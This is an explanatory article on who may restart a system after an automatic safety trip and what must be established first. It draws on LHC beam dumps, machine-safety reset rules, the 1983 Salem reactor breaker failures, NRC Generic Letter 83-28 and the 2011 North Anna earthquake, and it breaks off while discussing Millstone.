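# Who may restart a system after an automatic safety shutdown, and what must be known first

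## What is an automatic trip, and why is restarting a separate decision?

An automatic trip is a protective stop that equipment carries out by itself when a measured value or an event crosses a set limit. Nuclear reactors, steam boilers, factory robots and trains all trip, and stock exchanges do something similar. A trip ends a real or apparent danger, but whether the system should run again, when, and on whose authority is a separate decision. Many industries have specific rules for it. Developers of AI systems that can halt themselves now have to answer the same questions.

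### One trip from beginning to end

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 26.7-kilometre ring that collides beams of protons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched it off in June 2026 for a long upgrade. Trips were routine while it ran. In 2012, the protection equipment, rather than the operators, ended about two of every three high-intensity runs. At full design energy, each beam would carry 360 megajoules, which Wenninger (2016), in *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, compares to the energy in 80 kilograms of explosives. About ten millijoules per cubic centimetre is enough to make one of the superconducting magnets "quench", or stop superconducting.

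A trip could begin when a speck of dust, some tens of micrometres across, fell into the beam. Protons struck the speck and sent a shower of particles into the surrounding equipment. Around 4,000 loss monitors along the ring measured such showers, each with a threshold fixed in advance. Most specks raised the readings only slightly, but a single reading above its threshold was enough to break a signal loop that ran round the whole ring. Fast magnets then deflected the beam out of its path and into a ten-metre block of carbon. All this took at most about 270 microseconds, or three laps of the ring, which was too fast for anyone in the control room to have played a part.

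After the stop, the same signal loop blocked injection, so no new beam could enter. The main systems preserved their recordings of the last moments, and software analyzed them. Another automatic check determined whether the dumping equipment had worked properly and still had all its backups. Injection stayed blocked until the operating crew signed the analysis. If the software found a critical problem, only a machine-protection expert could lift the block.

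After that, the operators restarted cautiously. They could inject only a probe bunch into an empty ring, typically ten billion protons, which is too few to damage anything. A full beam could have 2,808 bunches, each about ten times as large. The operators made larger injections once some beam was circulating without trouble. The next collisions typically came about two hours after a dump, according to *Beam Loss Consequences* (Lerner, 2026). Within a few days, the protection experts reviewed the data again, independently of the crew.

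### Trip settings, false trips, resets and restarts

The threshold on the loss monitor is an example of a *trip setting*, the value at which a protective device acts. Engineers choose it in advance so that the device acts before the process reaches the *safety limit*, beyond which nobody can rely on a physical barrier or some other essential protection. A 1971 engineering standard for reactors, quoted in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, NRC (1999), calls for protective action to begin at values "established in the design bases", so the people on shift do not have to argue about the number while the reading is changing.

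How much room to leave is a matter of judgment. CERN's engineers based the first LHC thresholds on rather coarse estimates of what a magnet could withstand, then raised many of those thresholds with experience. If a trip setting is too close to normal running conditions, the system trips needlessly. To prevent this in boilers, *Boiler Operator*, training material from the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality, recommends at least 20 to 30°F between the normal temperature control and the high-temperature trip.

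A *false trip* is a protective stop with no real hazard behind it. Roughly 14% of the LHC's beam dumps in 2012 were false trips. Something had failed in the protection equipment itself, most often because radiation had upset the electronics that guard against quenches. A trip caused by dust was not false, because the beam loss was real. At first the two kinds looked much alike from the control room, since the beam was gone in both cases. Only an investigation could tell them apart. A *post-trip review* is an investigation of this kind that takes place before restart and also checks whether the protective equipment worked.

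A *reset* clears the stop signal so that the system can start again. A *restart* is the separate act of putting it back into operation. At the LHC, signing the analysis and lifting the block on injection amounted to the reset, and sending in the probe bunch began the restart. *Restart authority* is the right to decide that a halted system may resume and the duty to answer for that decision. The LHC's operating crew normally held this authority, but it passed to an expert when the software found something critical.

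### Why a reset must not start the machine

Many automatic stops hold even after the reading that caused them has returned to normal. A steam boiler, for example, can overheat if the water runs low while the burner is lit. The insurer AXA XL warns that the steam drum of a large boiler under full load can empty in less than a minute once the feedwater stops. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Automatic low-water fuel cutoff and/or water-feeding device* therefore requires an unattended steam boiler to have at least two devices that cut off the fuel when the water is low. The lower one must also lock the boiler out. If the burner could instead relight whenever the water came back, a failing pump could bring the boiler close to running dry repeatedly overnight without anyone knowing. With the lockout, someone has to go to the boiler. *Control of power boilers*, in Consulting-Specifying Engineer,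 calls for the operator to find and correct the cause before resetting a safety interlock by hand.

Restarting factory machinery needs a separate decision for a more urgent reason, because somebody may be inside. On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, 20, and three co-workers went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault, relying on the line to stay stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea to death, the U.S. Department of Labor (2016) reported. The company later pleaded guilty to a willful violation of a federal safety standard and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020).

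Machine-safety rules separate reset from restart to prevent this. The clearest text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies to new machinery from 20 January 2027. Releasing an emergency stop, under its Annex III, "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". That sentence covers stops that a person has triggered. A neighbouring clause reaches automatic ones as well, because it demands a deliberate action on a control for any restart after a stoppage, whatever the cause. (There is an exception for machinery in automatic mode, where a restart without intervention creates no hazard. Halts that end by themselves are a subject of their own.)

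The international standards have the same structure. ISO (1996), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops, allows no start command to take effect until someone has reset the stop. Clause 5.2.2 of ISO 13849-1, as reproduced in the PLCtalk forum thread *Manual reset function*, covers stops triggered by a safeguard, such as a sensor that detects an arm in the wrong place. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the reset must be a deliberate act on a separate device. It may work only if all the safeguards are operative, and it may not set anything in motion. Its sole effect is to make the control system ready for a separate start command.

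Separating the reset from the restart gives people two chances to notice something wrong. At the reset, someone has to ask whether the protection is back in service, and at the restart, whether everyone is clear and the machine ought to run. Under the European rules, the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or else the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, a warning must come before the machine starts, with time for people to get out or prevent the start. These measures do not cover movement that happens without a start command. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), a standard on unexpected start-up, also covers movement caused by gravity, compressed springs and wind.

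### Stopping on a hint, restarting on an explanation

It would be odd to demand a signed analysis before a stop. The LHC had 189 inputs to the system that could dump its beams, and Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes the permission to run as a logical "and" over all the conditions that apply in a given operating mode:

permit = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Each c is true or false. If any c turns false, the whole expression is false and the beam shuts off. Nobody has to know why that c turned false or whether the sensor was right.

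Stopping on one doubtful reading is crude, but it makes sense because there are only microseconds to act and failing to stop can do far more harm than stopping needlessly. A needless dump delayed the LHC by about two hours. By contrast, in 2004 a beam carrying around 2.5 megajoules went astray during extraction from the SPS, the smaller accelerator that feeds the LHC, and wrecked a section of vacuum chamber. The repair, which included replacing a magnet, took weeks, as Lerner recounts. A full-energy LHC beam would carry more than 140 times as much energy.

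None of this applies to the restart. There is usually time to check the system first. Without beam, the LHC had no permit to run but was still in a protected state, as Sakharov points out, so an extra hour of checking lost little more than physics data. There is also more to find out, because the signal that caused the trip is often no longer useful as evidence. The loss monitors go quiet after a dump because there is no beam left to lose, and they would be just as quiet if the fault were still there. The trip may also have damaged the protective equipment it used, so the LHC's dumping system was checked after every dump. If the check failed, operation stopped until an expert had verified the equipment.

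Sakharov divides the staff's recovery work after a genuine trip into four tasks: identifying what triggered it, verifying the state of the affected systems, restoring the protection functions, and demonstrating that the machine is again in a condition compatible with permitted operation. According to the same paper, beam may run only in states that are safe, permitted by the interlocks and authorised. Interlock permission is therefore necessary for a restart, but it is not a decision to restart.

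Restarting is also more restricted than stopping when people, rather than automatic systems, stop the work. On US offshore oil and gas facilities, everyone has the authority to stop work in the face of imminent danger, as the training provider OSHAcademy explains. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* reprints, work may resume when the one person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or no longer exists. The facility must also document that decision in writing as soon as practicable, though no paperwork is needed to stop work.

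### When staying stopped is the problem

Waiting after a trip takes up operating time. During its first years, the LHC spent only 30 to 35% of its scheduled time in stable collisions. Collision runs lasted six hours on average, when the best length would have been eight to twelve, and Wenninger attributes the shorter runs to trips. Lost time is a constant temptation to make the protection less sensitive. Sakharov advises leaving the protection requirement alone and improving the equipment, with better diagnostics, signal checking and thresholds. That is surely right in principle, but improving thresholds will sometimes mean raising them, as it did for many of CERN's loss monitors. Someone then has to judge whether the change comes from experience or impatience.

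Sometimes the stopped state is itself dangerous. The 1996 ISO standard does not allow an emergency stop to impair equipment designed to release trapped people, evidently because a machine may stop with somebody caught in it. A manual reset can also fail. A podcast episode from Kenexis, a consultancy on safety systems for process plants, is about the principle that a safety system that has put a plant into a safe state should keep it there until an operator steps in. The episode also describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses when an automatic reset becomes the lesser hazard. The case for keeping a system stopped until someone resets it depends on the stopped state being safe and staying safe long enough for people to find out what happened.

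### Four questions for any restart rule

Restart rules differ a great deal between a reactor, a railway and a stock exchange. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who decides that the system may resume?
2. What must that person know first?
3. Who can block the decision?
4. What happens if nobody finds the cause?

At the LHC, the crew decided whether to restart, and they needed the recorded data and a completed analysis first. If the software produced a critical finding or the dumping system failed its check, they could not restart until an expert had looked at the problem.

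The fourth is harder, at the LHC and nearly everywhere else. Wenninger describes very fast beam losses as the surprise of the LHC's early operation. Physicists nicknamed them UFOs, for "unidentified falling objects", once it was clear that something small was dropping into the beam. Between 2010 and 2012 they caused around 20 dumps a year. CERN's staff traced some of the dust to aluminium oxide inside the injection magnets, which they cleaned during the long shutdown of 2013 and 2014. Until then they kept restarting, knowing that the dust was still there. This was defensible because the protection kept working. No circulating beam quenched a superconducting magnet in those years, so restarting too soon would probably have led only to another dump and another two-hour delay. Restarting after an unexplained stop is much harder to justify where the next trip might come too late or not at all.

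## Who may restart a reactor after a trip, and what must be established first?

In the United States, the company that runs a reactor normally decides for itself whether to restart it after a trip. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidelines, two qualified people at the plant must first establish why the reactor tripped and whether its safety equipment worked. If either objects to a restart, the matter goes to a review committee. The NRC drew up this scheme after two incidents in February 1983 at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. After the first incident, managers restarted the reactor without realising that its automatic trip had failed.

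### Why the manual trip worked when the automatic one failed

Electrically powered latches held Salem's control rods up. Their current passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one dropped the rods into the core and shut the reactor down. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. In the undervoltage attachment, an electromagnet held back a spring, and cutting the current let the spring release the breaker. The shunt attachment needed current to act, but had more force to spare.

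As Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, explains, the automatic signal used only the undervoltage attachment, whereas the operators' switch used both. A stuck undervoltage attachment could therefore defeat the automatic trip and leave the manual one working. (William Dircks was the NRC's executive director for operations, and the evaluation is his staff's.)

Salem already had a history of such failures. One of Unit 2's breakers failed a test in August 1982, and on 6 January 1983 only one of that unit's two breakers opened during a real trip. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), blamed dirt and corrosion, and workers cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 as well. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality-assurance department never looked at it. PSE&G also did not know about two 1974 bulletins in which Westinghouse, the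 manufacturer, had recommended how to maintain the breakers. *Fission Stories #106*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, mentions an unapproved lubricant that may have contributed to the sticking, so the repair may have made things worse.

### Salem, 22 to 26 February 1983

Unit 1 was starting up on 22 February when a transfer from outside power to the plant's own supply failed and cut off one of the main electrical circuits. The feedwater pump in use lost its control power, a reactor coolant pump stopped and the normal lighting went out. About 20 seconds later, the water level in a steam generator reached the trip setting, and the protection system signalled a trip. The control room supervisor ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment, but the operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on before tripping the reactor.

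The manual trip came only 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, according to NRC (1983), a reply to questions from Senator Joseph Biden. Nobody in the control room noticed that neither breaker had opened on the automatic signal, probably because of the many other alarms and the trouble with the switch. The operators then cleared the panel that showed which alarm had come first, without noting it.

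The plant's staff reviewed the event before restarting. Their best evidence was a computer printout of the sequence of events, with times. They checked the order of events but ignored the intervals. The order looked normal, since the protection system had signaled a trip and the breakers had opened. But the breakers had taken 3.6 seconds to open, much longer than a healthy breaker would, and had opened only when the operator used the switch. The reviewers were concentrating on the lost circuit and the other faults behind the trip. On the afternoon of 23 February the assistant general manager, convinced that the staff had understood and corrected those problems, approved the restart.

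The NRC told Biden that, in retrospect, the restart was not properly justified. Its account gives no sign that anyone overruled a warning. Salem's staff looked into every trip, but they had no formal procedure for doing so, and no one was responsible for checking the times. Commissioner John Ahearne wanted the reply to Biden to add that the staff lacked training in reading the printout.

On 25 February the reactor was at 12% power when the water in a steam generator again fell to the trip setting, but both breakers stayed closed. The operators did not fully trust the alarm panel and checked other instruments first, so they took up to half a minute to trip the reactor by hand. They tripped it because of the plant's condition as they saw it, and took about another half an hour to recognise that the automatic trip had failed.

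An NRC team arrived the next day. No one discovered the earlier failure until the team's questions led PSE&G to examine the printout from 22 February more closely, according to NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

Neither failure did any harm, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. The NRC also analyzed for Biden what could have happened at full power with all feedwater lost. A manual trip within about a minute would still have prevented damage. After about a minute and a half, the pressure could have passed 3,200 pounds per square inch, above which valves needed for emergency cooling become more likely to deform. Westinghouse calculated a peak of 3,200 for Salem, while the NRC estimated 3,650 for a typical plant of the type. Shutting off the turbine in time would have kept the pressure well below 3,200 even with the control rods still out.

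The restart on 23 February also undercut the usual estimate of the risk. The Reactor Safety Study, an earlier assessment, had put the chance that a trip would fail at about 3.6 in 100,000 each time the reactor needed one. With n trips needed a year and a failure probability of p, the expected frequency of failures is

f = n × p = 10 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

or roughly one in 2,800 years. That estimate is of little use for a reactor whose breakers have just failed and which nobody has repaired. At Salem the next demand came within two days, and the breakers failed again.

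### What the NRC required before Salem could run again

PSE&G promised to keep the plant shut until the NRC was sure that the remedies were sufficient, according to a letter from the commission's chairman to New Jersey's governor (NRC, 1983). Workers had made the cause harder to find by lubricating all but one of the failed attachments shortly after the second failure, after which the fault would not recur. The remaining attachment was then damaged and could not be inspected. Westinghouse examined an attachment from one of the breakers and could not rule out friction, because the handling and fresh lubricant would have masked it.

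The NRC's consultants at the Franklin Research Center listed several likely contributors, including dust, missing lubricant, nicked surfaces and more frequent use than the designers intended. They found no single main cause. The NRC's staff eventually concluded that the cause was excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, and judged it "sufficiently identified for restart".

Because the explanation was only partly settled, the NRC wanted extensive proof that the replacements worked. Each new undervoltage attachment had to operate 25 times at the manufacturer and ten more times after installation, half an hour apart, without failing. PSE&G's original test programme would have allowed some failures if a longer run of successes followed. The NRC's consultant called this "wholly inappropriate", since even one failure pointed to severe problems in the mechanism.

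Before every startup, the staff also had to test the undervoltage attachments, the shunt attachments and the manual switches separately, unless they had done so in the previous 24 hours. On 22 February the rods had gone into the core because one device worked, and this had hidden the failure of another.

Under the new instructions, operators were to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the control room indicators showed a trip signal from the protection system, without first assessing the state of the whole plant. PSE&G gave all 56 of its licensed staff a three-hour course. NRC staff reviewed five of the exam papers and found that only one trainee had listed the seven steps of the manual trip without error. The NRC then had PSE&G make every licensed operator perform the steps in the right order, in the control room or a simulator, before the restart.

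Other conditions concerned management. PSE&G reviewed about 15,670 maintenance orders that its staff had marked as unrelated to safety. It found that staff had misclassified 35 under the rules of the time and that another 132 lacked documentation. The NRC's staff also proposed an order that made an outside consultant's review a condition of returning to power.

The consultant, Basic Energy Technology Associates, interviewed 16 people at the site and reported on 14 April, nine days after PSE&G hired it. It judged the short-term measures adequate, but before restart it also wanted the breakers' manufacturer to confirm in writing that the breakers were satisfactory, and the plant's own review committees to put their agreement in writing. It was concerned that most of the corrections so far dealt only with the breakers, not with broader aspects of how the plant ran.

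The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided themselves whether Salem could restart. They postponed the vote on 14 April because questions about management and training remained open, the chairman recalled at an NRC meeting later that month. New Jersey's Public Advocate petitioned for an order blocking the restart, and the NRC denied the petition on 29 April. The commission allowed Salem to restart and proposed an $850,000 penalty.

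Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that the underlying causes were known and resolved. He pointed out that the documents used for the restart decision had left out some of the most important violations, which the commission's enforcement papers later included. So an outside authority can also approve a restart on an incomplete record.

### The scheme for every plant: Generic Letter 83-28

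On 8 July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), to every company that operated a power reactor, was building one or had applied for an operating licence. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should trip and does not.) The NRC asked each company to show how it would ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". The letter also covered maintenance, testing and the trip breakers. Plants with breakers like Salem's had to make the automatic signal operate the shunt attachment as well.

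As the answers came in, the NRC's staff picked out their best features and turned them into guidelines for judging all the others. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists four restart criteria, all of which the plant must meet before anyone authorises a restart:

1. The review team has determined the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events.
2. The plant has taken near-term corrective action to remedy the cause.
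3. The team has analysed the event and found that the major safety systems responded within the specified limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a potential safety concern, such as a root cause that occurs much more often than expected.

Salem's first review came closest to meeting the second criterion, because its staff believed they had dealt with the electrical fault and the feedwater trouble. If they had looked at the times, they would have seen that the third was not met. The fourth is relevant because Salem had already had two breaker failures within six months, and a reviewer who knew about them would have had a reason to check the breakers first.

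To judge the third criterion, the reviewers compare the recorded data with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how each system should behave, and, where possible, with earlier trips of the same kind. This requires good records, so the generic letter had a separate item on equipment for recording and displaying the data. NRC's *Issue 75*, a later summary, explains that the data had to be good enough to diagnose the shutdown before restart and to determine whether the safety equipment had worked properly.

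The guidelines call for a review team with two key members. The leader should belong to plant management, at the level of shift supervisor or above, and should know how the plant runs, holding or having held a senior reactor operator's licence for it. The leader also needs the authority to obtain the people and data the review requires. The other member should be able to tell whether the plant's behaviour made physical sense. This person should be either a shift technical advisor, who advises the operating crew on engineering, or someone with a relevant engineering degree and special training in analysing how a reactor behaves during a disturbance.

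Both have to agree before the plant restarts. If either does not concur, the reactor stays shut until the Plant Operations Review Committee, or an equivalent group, has reviewed the trip. The committee must also make an independent assessment if any of the four criteria is unmet. The condition for restarting without the committee can be written in the same form as the permit for the LHC's beam:

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ ∧ c₄ ∧ L ∧ E

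The c's are the four criteria, and L and E are the agreement of the team leader and the engineer. Unlike at the LHC, a false term here only brings in more people, who may still recommend a restart. The two reviewers can therefore delay a restart but have no final veto. If they disagree, though, a manager who wants to restart the reactor cannot simply follow the one who favors it.

The guidelines also require procedures to preserve all the physical evidence that an independent assessment would need. Salem had shown the need for this, because nobody could reproduce the failure after workers had lubricated the attachments. The NRC planned to instruct its regional offices on preserving evidence after an incident, and it set out to improve how its staff judged whether an event should affect a plant's restart.

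A separate federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(m), governs who must be at the plant. A licensed senior operator may be at the facility or readily available on call during ordinary operation, but must be at the facility during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. The regulation does not authorize that person to restart the reactor and does not list anything they must find out first.

The generic letter has less legal force than its wording might suggest. The NRC used its power to demand information under oath, gave the companies 120 days to reply and left the schedule for improvements to negotiation. A company could decline an item if it gave a safety reason. The staff did reject some answers. According to a catalogue entry, NRC (2020), one company's reply of November 1983 did not meet the guidelines for post-trip review, and the NRC wanted more information within 30 days. In 1986 comments on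 file at the NRC, a utility cited the generic letter when it opposed a petition for a formal rule on restarting before the cause of a trip was known.

### Who signs at Salem

PSE&G wrote its new procedure, Administrative Directive 16, within weeks of the failures. After a trip, the senior shift supervisor and a second shift supervisor, also qualified as a technical advisor, fill in a form together. They record the reactor's state before the trip, any work in progress that could have contributed, equipment that was out of service, and alarms that were unusual or failed to sound. They attach the printout and the recorder charts, and check whether the panel showing the first alarm agrees with the printout. Before the restart, they also hold fact-finding sessions with the people involved.

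The operations manager may then authorise the restart if the evaluation clearly indicates the cause and shows that all equipment worked as designed. If either point is in doubt, the plant investigates further and its review committee considers the results before startup. In the version Dircks sent to the commissioners, the general manager decides these cases after hearing the committee's recommendations and determining that the unit can restart safely.

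The NRC's staff asked why the general manager, who was responsible for the whole facility, did not decide every restart. PSE&G replied that he or his assistant would always know about the event and could redirect the operations manager if necessary, and the staff accepted this. Routine restarts would now be approved at a lower level than the restart on 23 February, which an assistant general manager had approved. But that restart had gone wrong because information was missing, and requiring approval from someone more senior would not have provided it.

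The NRC staff were less satisfied with the reviewers' training. PSE&G had taught its operations staff to read the printouts from the two February events, but the NRC doubted that this would help them read the printout from another event, because they might not know how quickly each piece of equipment should respond. Until better training was in place, an instrument and controls supervisor who did know had to read the printout personally after every trip, before the plant restarted. This requirement addresses the mistake of 22 February more directly than any other change at Salem.

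The NRC later judged Salem's scheme against the finished guidelines and found it acceptable. According to the NRC, the senior shift supervisor files a report on the cause of the trip, the corrective action and how the safety systems performed, and the operations manager has final authority to grant or deny a restart. The company's Nuclear Support Department independently reviews every trip, though not necessarily before the restart. The NRC does not mention that either reviewer can block a restart by refusing to concur. The NRC staff evidently treated the two-person rule as good practice and were willing to accept other arrangements.

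### Reviewers who work for the owner

Everyone in this chain, from the shift supervisor to the review committee, works for the company that loses money while the reactor is shut down. There are still good reasons to use insiders, who know the plant, can question the crew while memories are fresh, and are there at any hour. An outside inspector would depend on them for most of the facts.

Salem's experience counts against this defence. The data had been available at the plant since 22 February, but nobody read them properly until an outside team asked questions. The NRC's staff also found habits at Salem that would weaken any internal check, since a reviewer's right to object helps little where people do not raise objections. First-line supervisors seemed to avoid raising issues beyond their own area of responsibility, and departments were isolated from one another. Managers tended to criticise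 poor performance mildly and then rationalise it.

A second signature helps most if the second person is likely to notice different things. Salem's two reviewers were both shift supervisors with senior operators' licences. They met the NRC's requirements, but if neither had known how fast a breaker should open, both could have signed in good faith. The supervisor who had to read the printout also worked for PSE&G, but he had expertise that the operating crew lacked. That made his review more independent, and it probably added more protection than another licensed operator's would have.

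The case for some outside involvement is stronger when the protective equipment has failed, because the company's own maintenance and earlier reviews are then in question. At Salem, the outside parties were the NRC's staff and consultants, the firm that reviewed PSE&G's investigation, and finally the commissioners. An ordinary trip in which everything works would hardly justify such an effort. Each of Salem's units had about ten feedwater disturbances a year, so there would have been many such trips to review.

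### Restarting on a probable cause

Generic Letter 83-28 refers to causes that are "fully understood", and the guidelines call for the root cause. In practice the requirement is looser. If the team cannot find the root cause, the committee assesses the event, and the guidelines do not forbid a restart if the committee cannot find it either. Under Salem's procedure, too, an unexplained trip moves the decision to more senior people, who must be satisfied that the reactor can run safely.

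Whether this is reasonable depends on what remains unexplained. Suppose a feedwater pump stops, the reactor trips as it should, and nobody can find out why the pump stopped. If the pump stops again after a restart, the likely result is another trip, as with the dust at the LHC. If the doubt is about the trip breakers, the reactor may have no automatic protection during the next disturbance. Under the guidelines, both cases go to the same committee, but the second calls for much stronger evidence.

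Salem's restart in 1983 was of the second kind, and the tests alone could not have justified it. By a standard rule of thumb, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Each new undervoltage attachment had passed 35 tests, which puts the limit at nearly 9%, thousands of times higher than the rate of 3.6 in 100,000 in the Reactor Safety Study. Having two breakers would help a great deal if they failed independently, but at Salem both had failed together twice. PSE&G also promised to bench-test the attachment through 1,000 operations after the restart, but that could at best have lowered the limit for a single device to 0.3%.

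The decision therefore also rested on the explanation. The old attachments were worn and poorly maintained, while the new ones had smoother latch surfaces, fresh lubricant and a maintenance schedule. If wear was the main cause, new parts should have removed it for a while. The tests before each startup could also catch a fault that the explanation had missed. The NRC gave PSE&G six months from the restart to determine how many times a breaker could operate before it needed replacing.

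## When does the regulator take over the decision to restart?

After an ordinary trip, the company that runs an American reactor decides whether to restart it. But if a pressure, temperature or other critical variable has gone past a safety limit, or a strong earthquake has shaken the plant, only the NRC can allow a restart. The NRC can also keep a plant shut after years of neglected problems. In Japan, restarting a reactor has come to depend on local politicians as well.

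### The line in 10 CFR 50.36

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the point at which the regulator takes over the decision to restart in 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*. This rule requires every reactor licence to include safety limits, and the company must set the related trips to act in time to keep the reactor within them.

There has to be some room between the setting and the limit, because instruments are slightly inaccurate and a reading can go on rising while the control rods fall. If s is the trip setting, e the largest likely measurement error, r the further rise before the trip takes effect and L the safety limit, the engineers need

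s + e + r < L

In a typical Westinghouse reactor, the high-pressure trip shuts the reactor down at about 2,385 pounds per square inch, and the safety limit for the cooling system is 2,735. If the pressure peaks at 2,450, the protection has worked as intended, and the company can review the trip and restart. A peak of 2,740 would mean that the equipment acted late, the setting was wrong, or the event was worse than anyone had allowed for. This would cast doubt on both the company's safety analysis and its opinion that the reactor was fit to run.

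If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC, review the matter, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. Under the regulation, operation "must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission".

The company's duties are lighter when an automatic safety system does not work as required but no variable passes a safety limit. The company must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down, and must still notify the NRC, review the matter and record the cause. But this part of the regulation does not require the NRC's permission to restart. That is surprising, because it would apply to a failure like that of Salem's trip breakers. In 1983 the NRC kept Salem shut by other means, starting with the owner's promise not to restart.

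### Why earthquakes have their own rule

An earthquake can crack a pipe support without pushing any reading in the control room past a limit. Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 100 therefore uses ground movement as the trigger. It defines two levels of shaking. The equipment needed for a safe shutdown must survive the stronger one, the design basis earthquake. The weaker one, the operating basis earthquake, "could reasonably be expected" at the site during the plant's life (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

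If the shaking exceeds the weaker level, the plant must shut down. Before restarting it, the owner must show the NRC that the earthquake did "no functional damage" to the equipment the plant needs to keep running safely. The NRC can therefore keep the plant shut without finding any damage.

### North Anna, 23 August to 11 November 2011

The two reactors at North Anna in Virginia were at full power on 23 August 2011 when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 11 miles away. Both tripped because their instruments detected an abnormally fast fall in neutron flux, a measure of the reactor's power, and not because of an earthquake sensor. Such a fall can mean that a control rod has dropped. The owner, Dominion, later concluded that the shaking had moved the detectors and the steel barrel around the core, and had slightly disturbed the water next to the fuel.

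The plant then lost its outside power. All four emergency diesel generators started, but one leaked coolant, and the operators replaced it with a fifth. The earthquake warning panel had no power for about eight seconds, so it gave no alarm.

According to the NRC, safety limits "were not approached", so under 10 CFR 50.36 alone Dominion could have decided on the restart itself, but the earthquake rule gave that decision to the NRC. North Anna was designed for a peak horizontal acceleration of 0.12 g on rock, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The US Geological Survey estimated that the earthquake had produced 0.26 g at the site, and the plant's own instruments showed that the shaking had exceeded the design basis at some frequencies.

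Peak acceleration is a poor guide to damage, however, because it does not reflect how long the shaking lasts. At NRC's *Briefing on North Anna* (2011), Dominion's engineers preferred a measure called cumulative absolute velocity, which adds up the acceleration over time. In its basic form it is

CAV = ∫ |a(t)| dt

where a(t) is the acceleration at time t. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had studied hundreds of earthquakes and concluded that well-built structures suffer no significant damage below 0.16 g-seconds. North Anna's highest value was 0.172, slightly over the threshold, but less than a third of the 0.588 that Dominion calculated for a design basis earthquake. In one direction, most of the energy had arrived within a single second.

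Serious damage was unlikely given these figures, but Dominion still had to look for it. The work took about 100,000 person-hours. Staff examined 134 systems and 141 structures, ran 445 tests on each unit and checked more than 10,000 steam generator tubes. They also dug up buried pipes and opened Unit 2's reactor vessel. They compared the results with measurements from before the earthquake where they could, because a pump can deteriorate and still pass a test. The most notable damage they recorded was broken concrete under a tank support in a turbine building. Outside, 25 of 27 casks of spent fuel had shifted by up to four and a half inches.

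Much of this followed the institute's guidance from the 1990s, which the NRC had endorsed with some exceptions. The guidance sorts damage into four levels and prescribes inspections for each. A Dominion vice-president pointed out that people had written it "not in the heat of battle", meaning before anyone had a reactor waiting to restart.

The NRC checked Dominion's findings for itself. On 30 September it sent a confirmatory action letter, which formally records what an owner has committed to do. Under the letter, North Anna would stay shut until the NRC gave written permission. NRC staff asked more than 130 questions and sent two inspection teams. They found that Dominion had not inspected the reactor vessel supports and might have to repeat parts of other inspections. They also thought Dominion's analysis of the trip had been too narrow. None of these omissions turned out to hide any damage.

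Although the rule referred to "the Commission", the decision belonged to Eric Leeds, director of the NRC's reactor office, unless the five commissioners chose to take it over as a matter of policy. Leeds approved the restart on 11 November, 80 days after the trip. He said in the NRC's announcement that Dominion "had to prove to us" that the safety systems had no functional damage. The approval came with commitments to study the fault, improve the earthquake instruments and update the plant's safety analysis. Dominion began restarting Unit 1 the same day, with NRC inspectors watching.

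Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear campaign group, complained in *NRC Rubberstamps Risky Reactor Restarts* (2011) that one reactor had been inadequately inspected and the other "almost not at all". The second charge is hard to reconcile with the 445 tests done on each unit. But Dominion had relied on inspections of Unit 2, which was due for refuelling, to judge the condition of the fuel and internal parts in Unit 1. The NRC accepted this for the internal parts because the two reactors had the same materials and layout. For the fuel, it also had engineering calculations and control rod tests from both units. That was reasonable, but the condition of Unit 1's fuel and internal parts was still inferred, since nobody had opened the reactor to check them.

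The NRC's test is clearer for plants licensed under its new Part 53. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to seismic events* (2026) requires the owner to demonstrate that the necessary features either had no functional damage or "have been repaired". The older wording mentions only the absence of damage, so a repaired plant would seem to fail the test if the wording were read literally.

### Holding a badly run plant down

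Some plants lose the right to restart even though there has been no earthquake or breach of a safety limit. In the 1990s the owner of Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut, shut its reactors because they did not comply with NRC regulations. A company that stops its own reactor for repairs can normally restart it when they are done, but Millstone's problems were so extensive that the NRC would not allow a restart until the owner had dealt with them.

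The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Millstone in May 1997. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (Lochbaum, 2013) reprints parts of its report. In 1996, an NRC team had found that Millstone's owner missed safety problems, had no adequate system for tracking repairs, and marked some unfinished repairs as finished. A former NRC inspector at the site had watched maintenance backlogs grow for years.

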